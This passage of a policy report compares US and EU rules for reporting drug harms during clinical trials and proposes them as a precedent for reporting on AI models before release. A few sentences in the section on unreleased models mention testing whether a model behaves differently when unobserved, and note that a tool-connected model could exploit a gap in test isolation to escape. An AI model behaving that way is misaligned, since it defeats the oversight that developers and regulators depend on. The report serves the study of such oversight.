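# Investigational drug safety reporting as a precedent for reporting on AI models before release

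## What is an investigational drug, and who watches it before approval?

An investigational drug is one that researchers give to people in a study to learn what it does to them. Usually, no regulator has approved it for sale yet. During the study, the company sponsoring it must by law tell the regulator within days about any serious, unexpected harm that the drug may have caused, but the study normally continues after such a report.

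Proposals to regulate AI like drugs usually concern approval before sale. The safety reporting duty applies earlier, and it may be the closer precedent for companies that use and test their most capable AI models for weeks or months before releasing them to the public.

### The drug and the people around it

A company ordinarily needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug in the United States. The evidence for approval has to come from giving the drug to people, so the law makes an exception for companies that file an investigational new drug application, or IND. While the IND is in effect, the drug is exempt from the approval requirement, according to *Investigational New Drug Application* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The company may ship the drug for use in trials, but it may not test market it or promote it as safe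 or effective, and it needs the FDA's written permission to charge for it. The same rules can apply to an approved drug, for instance when a company wants to study it at a dose that significantly raises the risk.

The investigational new drug application (IND) contains the results of animal studies, details of how the drug is made, data from any earlier use in people, and the protocol, or written plan, for the study. The FDA has 30 days to review the application before the first trial begins.

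Four parties then help watch the trial. The sponsor is the company, university, agency or person that starts the trial and takes responsibility for it. Sponsors usually leave treatment to the investigators, the doctors who run the trial at each hospital or clinic. Each investigator commits in writing to follow the protocol, conduct or supervise the study in person, tell the subjects that the drug is investigational, and report adverse events to the sponsor, according to Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, a history that the FDA publishes.

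An ethics committee, which in the United States is usually an institutional review board, must approve the protocol before the study starts and keeps the study under review afterwards. It protects the rights, safety and well-being of the people in the trial. The regulator (the FDA in the United States) also does this in every phase, and in the later phases it assesses whether the study is scientifically good enough to support a decision on approval. A sponsor that wants to raise the dose beyond the protocol must therefore submit the change to the FDA and obtain the committee's approval. But if a change removes an immediate hazard to the subjects, the sponsor can make it at once and notify both bodies afterwards.

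Information about harm travels up this chain. A patient tells the investigator about a fainting spell, the investigator tells the sponsor, and the sponsor compares it with reports from other sites and decides whether the FDA and the other investigators need to know. The sponsor therefore has the fullest view of the trial. It often also has the most money at stake in the result, which is one reason the law does not leave reporting to its discretion.

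### The three phases

Trials of a new drug generally run in three phases, which can overlap. The usual trial sizes in the table come from the eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*. The phase lengths and the shares of drugs that move on come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a plain-language guide to clinical research. *Step 3* gives slightly different trial sizes (up to 100 people in Phase 1, and 300 to 3,000 in Phase 3).

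| Phase | Usual number of people | Usual length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80 | Several months | How the body handles the drug; side effects as the dose rises | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Early evidence of benefit; common short-term side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | 1 to 4 years | Overall balance of benefit and risk | About 25–30% |

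Multiplying the shares shows that roughly 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 reach the market. A reporting duty that began at approval would miss all the harm the others do during testing.

The size of a trial also limits what it can reveal. If a drug causes liver failure in one person in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one case is about 8% among 80 subjects and about 95% among 3,000. Some dangers will surface only late in the programme, after smaller studies have gone well, so a single check before the first dose cannot replace continued reporting.

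### How regulators came to oversee trials

The FDA has reviewed the safety of new drugs before sale since 1938, but according to Junod it did not use its authority to regulate trials until 1961. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, did not go on sale in the United States at the time because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the manufacturer for more data. But while the application was pending, the company distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that at least 207 of these patients were pregnant and that 17 of them later reported having infants with malformations. Many patients did not know the drug was experimental, and no law required their doctors to record who had taken it. Congress responded with the drug amendments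 of 1962. Sponsors now had to give the FDA a detailed outline of each study, monitor its progress and keep reporting their findings, and subjects had to give informed consent. The investigational drug rules of 1963 set up the IND and defined the phases.

Europe legislated later, with a 2001 directive that, according to European Sources Online (2014), set out basic principles for clinical trials across the European Union. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) repealed and replaced it. The current reporting rules took effect on 31 January 2022, as stated in *Reporting safety information on clinical trials* by the European Medicines Agency (EMA).

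The US approval process worked as intended and kept thalidomide off the market. People in the United States were still harmed while the drug was experimental, and the regulator had almost no information about who was using it then.

### Five terms

The reporting duty depends on a few terms, most of which have looser meanings in ordinary speech. The eCFR's *IND safety reporting* gives the US definitions. The examples use an imaginary trial of a blood-pressure tablet.

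An **adverse event** is any harmful medical occurrence during use of a drug, whether or not it is related to the drug. If a woman in the trial slips on ice and breaks her wrist, the broken wrist is an adverse event.

An adverse event is a **suspected adverse reaction** if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. The US rule requires some evidence of a causal link, so being unable to rule one out is not enough. The broken wrist would qualify if the woman fell because she fainted and fainting had proved clearly more common among people taking the tablet than among those taking a dummy pill.

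An event is **serious** if it causes death, endangers life, or leads to a hospital stay, lasting incapacity or a birth defect. A comparable medical event that needs treatment to prevent one of these outcomes also counts. A fainting fit that leads to a hospital admission is therefore serious, but a headache is not serious just because it is painful. An event counts as serious if either the investigator or the sponsor judges that it meets this definition.

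The **investigator brochure** is the document in which the sponsor sets out what it knows about the drug, including the side effects doctors should expect based on experience so far. It is like the leaflet in a box of tablets, but it is written for the doctors running the trial, and the sponsor updates it as evidence comes in.

An event is **unexpected** if the brochure does not list it, or does not list it at the severity or specificity that the doctors observed. If the brochure for the blood-pressure tablet mentions a mild rash and a man's skin blisters and peels, the blistering is unexpected. The rule contains a similar example, in which the brochure mentions only hepatitis and some of the patient's liver tissue dies. A side effect of related drugs also remains unexpected until the brochure lists it for this drug, even if every doctor in the trial predicted it.

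An event counts as unexpected if it is not on the list of expected events that the sponsor wrote beforehand and gave to the FDA, so nobody has to establish what the sponsor was thinking. The sponsor must send the rapid report when an event is serious, unexpected and suspected of coming from the drug.

### Two meanings of "an FDA for AI"

In AI policy, the phrase "an FDA for AI" nearly always refers to approval. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommended a "pre-market approval gate" for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, floated an order under which new models would come out "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*,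 2026). An order Trump signed in June left review before release voluntary, and a commentator at Just Security, a law and policy site, read it as ruling out an FDA for AI. In October the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called for an approval system of this kind, according to *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026).

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a drug. Separately, for years before that decision, it receives reports about what the drug is doing to the people who take it in trials. Approval is a yes-or-no judgement on the finished product. The FDA doesn't have to make that judgement when it receives a safety report about something that has happened in a trial, and in most cases the trial continues.

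Writers on AI sometimes refer to drug trials. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) contrasts drug companies, which must run their trials under an FDA framework, with AI companies, whose testing "happens behind closed doors". Hatheway's main concern is independent verification, but the contrast also applies to reporting. The subject here is reporting while a product is still experimental. Whether AI models should also need approval is a separate dispute, and matters here only where reporting depends on approval.

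### An AI model before its release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws usually identify these models by the amount of computation used in training, the process by which a model acquires its abilities from data. The US order of June 2026 uses a classified benchmark instead, according to *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a briefing by the law firm Fenwick.

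Before a developer releases an AI model to the public, its own staff use the model, for example to write software or to help with research on the next model. This is called internal use. During the same period, the developer does pre-release testing, in which employees and sometimes outside evaluators give the model tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves. They may test whether it can break into a computer network, or whether it follows its instructions when nobody is checking. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says this stage lasts weeks or months. Its example is Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, which was available inside Anthropic, its developer, for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

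Maheshwari and colleagues point to three government frameworks that address the risks of internal use of AI models: one in the European Union, one in New York, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the California act's first year. The June order provides for government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, under a framework that the White House intends to keep secret, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). The FDA also has 30 days to review an IND, but that period comes before the first person in the trial takes the drug. The window for AI models comes before public release, by which time the developer's staff may have been working with the model for weeks.

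That difference matters because an unreleased model can affect people who are not customers, may never have heard of it, and never agreed to take part in an experiment. A drug can harm only someone who takes it, and before approval those people are mostly trial subjects. A model can have effects wherever its developer's computers have a connection. To make a model useful, or to test it properly, developers link it to tools such as a program that executes commands, a web browser, an email account, or a store of code. The model can then alter files, send messages, or probe a machine that belongs to somebody else. Testers try to prevent this by isolating the test environment from the rest of the internet, but a gap in that isolation or a wrong setting can leave the model a way out.

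Like drug sponsors, AI developers go through a period when their product is not yet for sale but can already cause harm, and when they know far more about it than any public authority does. For drugs, legislators covered this period with a conditional exemption, a document of known risks, people with assigned duties, and a rule about which events must be reported to the regulator. Which of these parts carry over to AI models, and which depend on something that only medicine has?

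## What must a sponsor tell the FDA during a trial, and how fast?

In the United States, 21 CFR 312.32 (section 312.32 in title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations) requires a drug trial's sponsor to report harm during the trial. The FDA rewrote the section in 2010. The notice that announced the change, FDA's *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements* (2010), explains much of the wording in its answers to public objections. The sponsor gathers the information, decides what qualifies for reporting, and must send it to the FDA within 7 or 15 days.

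### From the clinic to the sponsor

The first step is the investigator's report to the sponsor, which a companion rule, section 312.64(b), covers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigator reports* (2011) requires an investigator to immediately report any serious adverse event, "whether or not considered drug related", even if the protocol or investigator brochure already lists it. The investigator must also state whether there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event. Investigators report non-serious events on the timetable in the protocol.

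The requirement to report "immediately" leaves a little time for checking. The FDA accepted in 2010 that an investigator may need a day to confirm the event. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the 2021 draft of FDA's *Investigator Responsibilities* (2025) generally allowed one calendar day after the investigator recognised the event.

Investigators, the doctors running the trial at each site, send the sponsor every serious adverse event with an opinion on whether the drug caused it, and the sponsor decides which events to report to the FDA. The FDA wanted the investigators' opinion because they know the patient's history and other medicines, which helps particularly where the disease itself causes many of the events. The sponsor makes the decision because only it has the reports from every site, and a collection of cases usually leaves less doubt about the cause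 than a single case does.

A sponsor must promptly review all safety information it receives, from any country and not just from its own trial. The eCFR lists animal and laboratory studies, published and unpublished papers, reports from foreign regulators, and experience from countries where the drug is already on sale. One commenter pointed out that people also hear about harms at conferences and in private meetings. The FDA agreed that such information can be reportable too, and said its list was only a set of examples.

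### Four kinds of report

The sponsor must send an IND safety report in any of four situations. The examples below continue the imaginary trial of a blood-pressure tablet.

| What the sponsor must report | Example | Must a trial participant have come to harm? |
|---|---|---|
| A suspected adverse reaction that is both serious and unexpected | A patient dies of liver failure, and the brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes (a sign of strain on the liver in a blood test) | Yes |
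| Findings from other studies that suggest a significant risk to people | A separate study shows that a common antibiotic raises the tablet to dangerous levels in the blood | No |
| Findings from animal or laboratory tests that suggest a significant risk to people | The tablet causes birth defects in rabbits | No |
| A clinically important rise in the rate of a serious suspected reaction | The brochure puts fainting that leads to a hospital stay at 1 patient in 200, and the trial is seeing 1 in 50 | Yes |

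The second category covers findings from population studies, pooled analyses and clinical studies, whoever ran them and whether or not they took place under an IND. A sponsor may therefore have to report a result published by a university abroad. Sponsors can recognise a reportable finding under the rule because it would ordinarily lead them to change the protocol, the consent form or the brochure for safety reasons, beyond a routine update.

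The rule's examples of reportable findings from animal and laboratory tests are damage to genes, birth defects, cancer, and serious harm to an organ at or near the exposure expected in people. Several commenters opposed including test-tube studies. They argued that much of this work is exploratory, that its meaning for people often becomes clear only later, and that a duty to report it might discourage companies from doing it. The FDA kept the duty, but a sponsor has to report only once it determines that the finding suggests a significant risk in humans, and it should not delay after that. The FDA said that it would not expect a sponsor to repeat a long-term cancer study before reporting the result, and that a sponsor can generally decide whether a finding suggests such a risk before the final study report is complete.

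Under these two categories, a sponsor may owe the FDA a report even if every patient in its trial is well, for example because of another laboratory's findings in rabbits. The rule therefore covers evidence of danger as well as actual harm. This matters for the comparison with AI because much of what a developer learns before release also comes from worrying test results, with nobody hurt.

The fourth category, a "clinically important" rise in the rate of a known reaction, covers increases that the first one misses. Once the brochure lists a reaction, it counts as expected, and a single further case no longer calls for a rapid report. A known reaction could therefore become four times as common without any one case qualifying. The FDA first proposed leaving such increases to the sponsor's annual report. It changed its mind after a commenter argued that an increase can reveal a wider danger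 than previously known, and after looking again at an international guideline that recommended rapid reporting. The agency set no percentage for a clinically important rise. The sponsor has to weigh the people in the study, the nature of the reaction and the size of the increase, and the FDA conceded that a reliable baseline rate will not always exist.

### Three tests for a single case

Most of the rule's detail concerns the first category, which covers only events that are serious, unexpected and suspected of being caused by the drug.

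Either the investigator or the sponsor can classify an event as serious, so a disagreement on that point makes a report more likely. The sponsor decides whether the event is unexpected, by comparing it with the brochure, and has the final say on causation. An earlier draft of the rule would have given the investigator's opinion on causation equal weight, but the FDA withdrew that wording. A sponsor may therefore overrule a doctor who suspects the drug, but the doctor's assessment remains in the report the sponsor received. The sponsor must keep its safety records for two years after approval or after the research ends, and the FDA may audit them.

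Even if the brochure lists a related event, an event is unexpected if it is more severe or more specific than the one listed. The death of liver tissue is unexpected if the brochure lists only raised liver enzymes, because it is more severe. For specificity, the rule gives the example of a patient with inflamed blood vessels in the brain when the brochure lists only "cerebral vascular accidents", or strokes.

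Some commenters pointed out that a sponsor could exploit this test by filling the brochure with a long list of possible harms, so that hardly any event would be unexpected. The FDA answered that such lists are inappropriate because they obscure the risks that doctors need to know about. It said the brochure should generally contain only events that people taking the drug have had and that the drug is suspected or known to have caused. A new reaction stays unexpected until the sponsor updates the brochure, so second and third cases before then also need rapid reports. The sponsor still decides whether to add an event, which the FDA described as a matter of judgement.

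### Evidence that the drug was the cause

The eCFR gives three examples of evidence that a drug may have caused an event, and they differ in how many cases the sponsor needs.

A single case is enough to suggest that the drug caused an event if the event is otherwise rare and well known as an effect of drugs. The rule's examples are angioedema (a sudden swelling under the skin that can block the airway), liver injury, and Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels.

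Other events, such as a ruptured tendon (the rule's example), are not particularly associated with drugs but are uncommon among the people in the trial. For these events, "one or more" cases may count as evidence, and the sponsor has to decide how many are enough.

Some adverse events would happen even without the drug. In a long osteoporosis trial among elderly people, some will have heart attacks whether or not they take the drug, so a single heart attack is almost no evidence about the cause. The sponsor must instead do an aggregate analysis, comparing how often the event occurs in the treated group and in a control group, and report the event if it is more frequent in the treated group. The FDA used this trial as an example when it explained which events a sponsor may choose in advance to monitor this way. Heart attacks would be a reasonable choice, but the sponsor shouldn't include acute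 narrow-angle glaucoma, a sudden rise of pressure in the eye, because it is rare even among the elderly and a single case could be evidence that the drug caused it.

In 2003 the FDA proposed a much lower threshold, under which a reaction would count as suspected whenever the link to the drug "cannot be ruled out". Three commenters welcomed this as the cautious approach. Nearly all the others opposed it because nobody can completely rule out a link, so sponsors would have had to report almost every serious, unexpected event. The FDA dropped the proposal, and the threshold since then has been some positive evidence of a link, well short of proof. A sponsor that files a report does not admit that its drug caused the harm.

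### Seven days and fifteen days

The sponsor ordinarily has 15 calendar days to report, counted from the day it determines that the information qualifies under one of the four categories.

If an unexpected suspected reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the limit is shorter, and the sponsor must notify the FDA within 7 calendar days of first receiving the information. An event is "life-threatening" if the investigator or the sponsor believes it put the patient at immediate risk of death. A mild allergic rash does not qualify, even though a severe allergic reaction can kill. Both limits include weekends, and both are maximums, since the sponsor must report "as soon as possible".

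The day a sponsor received information is hard to dispute, but the sponsor controls when it reaches a determination and could postpone its own deadline by deciding slowly. The FDA addressed this for trial cases in its 2010 notice. Day zero for a serious and unexpected suspected reaction is the day the sponsor receives the information from the investigator, and the sponsor should seek any missing details. The sponsor has more room with findings from animals or from other people's studies. It must review that information "promptly", but the rule sets no number of days for the review.

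The FDA's website has added to the confusion. In April 2026, its page *IND Application Reporting* counted the 15 days from the sponsor's "initial receipt of the information", for both animal findings and reactions in patients. That matches the 2010 explanation for trial cases but not the text of the regulation. Some institutions count the same way. For example, Virginia Commonwealth University's web page *Reporting adverse events to FDA* tells researchers to count from when they are first notified. The FDA updated its page in June 2026, and *FDA Refreshes IND Safety Reporting Guidance Under 21 CFR 312.32* (Deo, 2026), a short trade-news item written with AI assistance, describes the new version as counting from the sponsor's determination. The regulation is binding, so the 15 days run from the determination. A sponsor that counts from receipt will meet the deadline on either reading.

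### Who receives the report, and what it contains

The sponsor sends the 7-day notice only to the FDA, but it sends the IND safety report, due within 15 days, to the FDA and to every investigator it supplies with the drug. These include doctors running studies under their own INDs. So a cardiologist in Texas testing the tablet against heart failure will learn about a death in a blood-pressure trial in Ohio.

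Investigators then pass the report to their ethics committees. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, tells its own researchers in *Guidance on submitting IND safety reports to the IRB* that all IND safety reports must go to the committee. A companion page, *IND Safety Reports*, adds that this applies even if the investigator thinks the report is irrelevant to the study.

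In every IND safety report, the sponsor must identify all the earlier safety reports it has sent about a similar reaction and analyse what the new case means in light of them. The search must cover every IND the sponsor holds and any other relevant information it knows of. One commenter asked the FDA to drop this requirement, arguing that companies already review their data periodically. The FDA refused, calling the information critical. Without the requirement, an FDA reviewer who received a report of a fifth liver injury might not know about the four earlier ones in different trials.

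The first report is often incomplete, because the deadline may come before the laboratory results. The sponsor must keep investigating and send relevant new information as soon as it has it, labeled "Followup IND Safety Report". It sends small corrections only to the FDA, and must send investigators a follow-up only if the information significantly affects patient care or the conduct of the study. If an event that at first seemed not to qualify for reporting turns out to qualify, the sponsor has 15 days from that determination to report it. The sponsor also has 15 days to provide any additional data the FDA requests.

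### Deaths that the trial is counting

Some trials count deaths or heart attacks to find out whether the drug prevents them. These events are the trial's endpoints, the outcomes researchers use to judge the drug. If the sponsor reported each one as a suspected harm, most of the reports would describe effects of the disease rather than the drug. Under the rule, sponsors therefore report endpoints as the protocol describes and ordinarily leave them out of IND safety reports. The exception is an endpoint with evidence that the drug caused it. For example, in a trial that counts deaths from any cause, the sponsor must still rapidly report a death from anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction.

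Reporting can also interfere with blinding. In a blinded trial, patients and their doctors do not know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo, so their hopes cannot affect the results. Companies feared that constant reporting would force them to check repeatedly which treatment a patient was receiving. The FDA expects the sponsor to break the blind for a case that needs a rapid report, partly because doctors may need to know the treatment to care for the patient. It does not believe that unblinding a few informative cases will damage a study.

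If a sponsor can protect patients without breaking the blind, it may agree with the FDA in advance on a different reporting arrangement and write it into the protocol. Under the same provision, the FDA can require more reporting than usual, such as continued rapid reports of a reaction already listed in the brochure, so that it can track how often the reaction occurs. One commenter called these arrangements a loophole for underreporting. The FDA replied that it expected greater vigilance, because the sponsor and the agency would have identified the events to watch beforehand.

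### Filing in 2026

For years sponsors sent their reports as PDF files, which the FDA called "inefficient and labor intensive" to review and track (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA shifts IND safety reporting over to FAERS in finalized guidance*). Reviewers had to open documents to compare cases. Since 1 April 2026, commercial sponsors have had to file reports of serious and unexpected suspected reactions as structured data, with the facts of the case in separate fields. These reports go into the same database as reports on drugs already on sale, which the FDA now calls the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) and used to call FAERS.

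According to the FDA, companies with suitable software send the case from their own database to the agency's in an international format called E2B(R3). Other companies type the details into a web form.

The FDA's *Providing Regulatory Submissions in Electronic Format* (2024) sets this requirement. FDA guidance is normally only a recommendation, but this document is binding because Congress authorised the agency to set electronic formats through guidance. It covers reports in the first category, whether due in 7 or 15 days. It doesn't cover the other three categories, so sponsors still send a warning from an animal study as a written document for FDA reviewers to read. Noncommercial INDs, such as a university doctor's own study, are exempt, although the FDA encourages those sponsors to use the new format too. Sponsors can ask for a temporary waiver after an event such as a natural disaster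 or a malware attack.

### One death, day by day

Suppose a 61-year-old man is taking part in the blood-pressure trial, which is blinded. The brochure lists raised liver enzymes but no more serious liver problem. The sponsor is a commercial company that is also running a second trial, in heart failure.

| Date in 2026 | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 June | – | The man dies in hospital of liver failure. |
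| Tuesday 2 June | 0 | The hospital telephones the investigator, who confirms the death and reports it to the sponsor that afternoon. She suspects a virus and writes that the tablet was probably not to blame. |
| Wednesday 3 June | 1 | The sponsor's safety doctor applies the three tests. The event is serious, because the man died. It is unexpected, because liver failure is more severe than raised enzymes. The doctor breaks the blind and finds that the man was taking the tablet. Since liver injury is an event for which one case can be enough, he treats the death as a suspected reaction despite the investigator's doubts, and asks the hospital for virus tests. |
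| Friday 5 June | 3 | A search of the sponsor's earlier reports turns up a woman in the heart-failure trial who had jaundice and recovered. |
| Monday 8 June | 6 | The sponsor notifies the FDA, one day before the 7-day limit. |
| Monday 15 June | 13 | The sponsor sends the IND safety report, with its analysis of both cases, to the FDA and to every investigator in both trials. The investigators forward it to their ethics committees. |
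| Friday 26 June | 24 | The virus tests come back negative, and the post-mortem shows widespread death of liver tissue. The sponsor files a follow-up report the same day. |
| Monday 6 July | 34 | The FDA asks for the liver tests of everyone who has taken the tablet. The sponsor has until 21 July to send them. |

The sponsor counted both time limits from 2 June, so the full report was due on 17 June. It might have argued for 18 June based on the regulation's wording alone, because its doctor reached his conclusion on 3 June. The 7-day deadline was 9 June either way.

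If the man had been taking the dummy pill, the tablet could not have killed him, and the sponsor would have had no reaction to report. If he had been hospitalized with jaundice but recovered without ever being in immediate danger, only the 15-day limit would have applied. If the virus tests had come back positive in the first week, the sponsor would have had to decide whether there was still any evidence that the tablet had killed him.

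Section 312.32 does not require the trial to stop in the meantime. Patients keep taking the tablet unless the sponsor changes the study or the FDA imposes a clinical hold. The sponsor will probably add liver failure to the brochure and tell investigators to test their patients' blood more often. After updating the brochure, the sponsor must watch whether liver failure becomes more common than the rate listed there.

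## How do the EU's duties on suspected unexpected serious reactions differ?

In the European Union, a sponsor must send a rapid report on every suspected unexpected serious adverse reaction (SUSAR). The time limits are 7 and 15 days, as in the United States, and the key terms mean nearly the same. But EU sponsors have less discretion. A US sponsor, unlike an EU one, has the final say on whether its drug may have caused an event and can, under the wording of the US rule, decide when its 15 days begin.

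The duties are in Chapter VII and Annex III of the EU's clinical trials law, Regulation (EU) No 536/2014. The European Commission explains them in a question-and-answer document for sponsors.

### From the doctor to the regulator

In the EU, an investigator must tell the sponsor about a serious adverse event within 24 hours of learning of it. The US rule requires investigators to report "immediately", which means much the same in practice. An EU protocol can exempt certain serious events from immediate reporting. For example, the protocol for an advanced cancer trial might exempt hospital stays that the disease often causes.

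The sponsor then has 7 days from becoming aware of the reaction to report a fatal or life-threatening SUSAR, or 15 days for any other SUSAR. If it does not yet have all the details of a death, it can send an incomplete report within the 7 days and complete it within another 8. If a patient's condition becomes life-threatening only later, the sponsor has 7 days from learning that. When it receives significant new information about a case it has already reported, it has another 15 days to send a follow-up report. A US sponsor must send follow-up information as soon as it has it, with no fixed number of days.

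European Union law applies the same reporting duty to medication errors, pregnancies, misuse of the drug and other uses outside the protocol. The duty continues after the trial ends. Doctors need not keep monitoring their former subjects, but if they learn of a serious event that they suspect the drug caused, they must tell the sponsor, and the sponsor must report any SUSAR it learns of this way.

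### When the doctor and the sponsor disagree

Suppose an investigator in Lyon believes that the blood-pressure tablet from the earlier examples gave her patient hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver. The sponsor's safety doctor thinks a virus caused it. Under the US rule, the sponsor could conclude that there was no evidence that the tablet was the cause and send no report. In the EU, the sponsor may not downgrade the investigator's assessment. If the reaction is also serious and unexpected, the sponsor must report it and include both opinions. It may, however, treat an event as related to the drug when she does not.

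The formal test of causation in Annex III is close to the American one: whether the available evidence supports a "reasonable possibility" of a causal link. The two systems differ more when nobody can tell whether the drug caused the event. If the investigator gives no opinion, the sponsor must ask for one. If the investigator still cannot decide, the European Commission and the CCMO, the Dutch authority for research on human subjects, both instruct the sponsor to treat the event as related unless it is obviously unrelated. The CCMO also describes a five-grade scale from "not related" to "definitely related", on which "possibly related" is enough for an event to count as related.

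The EU approach probably produces more reports of single cases with weak evidence, because one doctor's suspicion can be enough. But the company, which has money at stake in the result, can't keep a case from the regulator by disagreeing with the doctor who treated the patient.

### A list fixed in advance

An EU sponsor decides whether a reaction is unexpected by comparing it with the **reference safety information**, a list of the serious reactions the sponsor already expects from the drug. For a drug without EU approval, this list must be a clearly separate section of the investigator brochure. For an approved drug in its approved use, the sponsor uses the side-effects section of the official product information.

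The Commission's guidance is strict about what a sponsor can put on the list:

- Doctors must normally have observed the reaction more than once, and the sponsor needs reasonable evidence that the drug caused it. A prediction from the drug's chemistry is not enough.
- Each entry must be a specific medical term. "Pneumonia" is acceptable, but "infections" is not.
- Each entry needs a frequency or a count. In the Commission's sample table, 33 of 328 people taking a drug had myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle.
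- If the drug has no approval in the EU or a comparable jurisdiction, the list may never include a fatal reaction. Every death that someone suspects the drug of causing is then unexpected, even if it is the fifth.

Early in a drug's development the list may be empty, and the sponsor must then state that it expects no serious reactions. A more severe or more specific form of a listed reaction still counts as unexpected, as it does under the US rule.

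Whether a reaction is expected depends on the version of the list in force when it occurred. Without that condition, a sponsor could add liver injury to its list after the first case and treat the second as expected. A US sponsor decides for itself when to update the brochure. In the EU, adding a reaction to the list is a "substantial modification" of the trial, and the sponsor cannot use the new version until a member state has authorised it. The Commission recommends one update a year, alongside the annual safety report.

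It would be dangerous for doctors to rely on such a slowly changing list for treatment, so the sponsor can add an urgent warning to other parts of the brochure at any time. This alerts doctors immediately, but the sponsor must keep reporting further cases until an authority agrees that the reaction is expected. A reporting rule for AI could likewise let a developer warn its staff about a newly discovered behaviour without ending its duty to report the behaviour when it recurs.

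Official guidance is less clear about known reactions that become more common. The Commission treats a reaction as a SUSAR if its frequency is higher than the list states, and Annex III also mentions increased occurrence. But the European Medicines Agency (EMA) gives an unexpected increase in expected serious reactions as an example of an "unexpected event", which sponsors report through a different system, the Clinical Trials Information System. Sponsors also report worrying findings from animal studies there. In the United States, all of these belong in an IND safety report.

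### Trials abroad and sister companies

Under Article 42, a sponsor with a trial in at least one member state must report every SUSAR in that trial, including those at hospitals outside the EU. The sponsor must also report SUSARs from certain trials held entirely outside the EU, if those trials involve the same active substance, the ingredient that produces the drug's effect. This applies regardless of the drug's form, its strength or the disease under study.

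Suppose a company is testing the blood-pressure tablet in France and the same substance as an injection for heart failure, only in Brazil. If a Brazilian patient has a SUSAR, the company must report it in the EU. The duty also applies if the Brazilian trial belongs to a sister company with the same parent, so a company can't avoid it by putting its foreign trials into a separate subsidiary. It applies too if the trial belongs to a partner developing the drug jointly under a formal agreement. Merely supplying the drug or safety information to a company that may later sell it does not count as joint development.

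If an unrelated company ran the Brazilian trial, the French sponsor would have no SUSAR to report. The US duty is broader here, since it includes significant findings from other people's studies. An EU sponsor also does not report SUSARs from another company's trial in the EU, even if it reads about them in a journal. That company must report them itself.

Different rules apply to auxiliary medicines, which patients receive for the needs of the trial but which are not under study. Reporting on them generally follows the law on medicines already on sale, unless they may have interacted with the drug under test.

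### Who may break the blind

Before reporting a possible SUSAR from a blinded trial, the sponsor must find out what the patient was taking. Annex III allows it to break the blind only for that patient. The people running the trial, including the investigators, and the statisticians who will analyse the results must remain blinded. Only people who need the information for safety work may have it, such as the staff preparing the report or members of a data safety monitoring board, which reviews safety data during the trial. An investigator may break the blind for a patient only if that patient's safety depends on it, for instance to choose an emergency treatment.

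Many trials compare the new drug with an existing one. The Commission requires the sponsor to unblind a case if the reaction would be unexpected for either drug, and to report SUSARs from the comparison drug too. Even a placebo can occasionally produce a reportable case, if a participant reacts to an inactive ingredient or an impurity.

As in the United States, the protocol can exempt events from reporting if the disease itself often causes them. In the EU, though, such an event must still be reported if it is serious and unexpected and the investigator suspects the drug caused it.

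The EU's concern for blinding also affects what other investigators receive. A US sponsor must send each IND safety report to all participating investigators. The Commission advises EU sponsors that they generally should not send investigators individual unblinded reports. Instead, sponsors should write to investigators about changes in the drug's risks and, where possible, include a list of SUSARs from the investigators' own country. Investigators then receive fewer reports but depend more on the sponsor's summary.

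### One database, one assessing country

Sponsors send SUSARs to EudraVigilance, EMA's electronic database, and EMA forwards them to the member states where the trial is taking place. In *Reporting of suspected serious unexpected adverse reactions to the EudraVigilance database* (2024), the Danish Medicines Agency tells sponsors not to also send the same report to national authorities. A sponsor without the resources to use the database can, if the member state agrees, report to the country where the reaction occurred, and that country enters the case in the database.

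The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/20* (2022) gives each active substance a single "safety assessing Member State" once at least two countries have authorised trials of it. This is meant to prevent countries from duplicating one another's assessments, or from each assuming that another is looking more closely. Countries have seven days to volunteer. If none does, the country that led the review of the trial application appoints one. If a substance is being tested in only one country, that country's authority remains responsible for it.

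The assessing country works as follows:

1. It screens the database for new SUSARs at least every 15 days, or every 30 days if it chooses to for a drug with EU approval. It must screen more often if little is known about the substance.
2. If it finds a safety concern, it submits an initial assessment within 15 days of the screening and notifies all the countries with trials of that substance.
3. It can ask the sponsor for more information. If the sponsor does not acknowledge the request in time, the assessing country tells the others, so that they can consider corrective measures.
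4. Where necessary, it recommends action. Each country decides what to do about the trials on its own territory.

One country assesses the safety of a substance across all the sponsors testing it. If two competing companies each see one unusual liver injury, they may not recognise a pattern, but the assessing country can. Ethics committees take part in the assessment if national law provides for it, and sponsors do not have to send them SUSARs directly.

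A non-fatal SUSAR may wait 45 days for an initial assessment after the sponsor learns of it. It may reach the database after 15 days, wait up to 15 more for the next screening, and wait another 15 for the assessment. The assessing country must act faster if the risk to participants requires it, and the other countries can see the reports and take their own measures without waiting.

### One case of hepatitis under both laws

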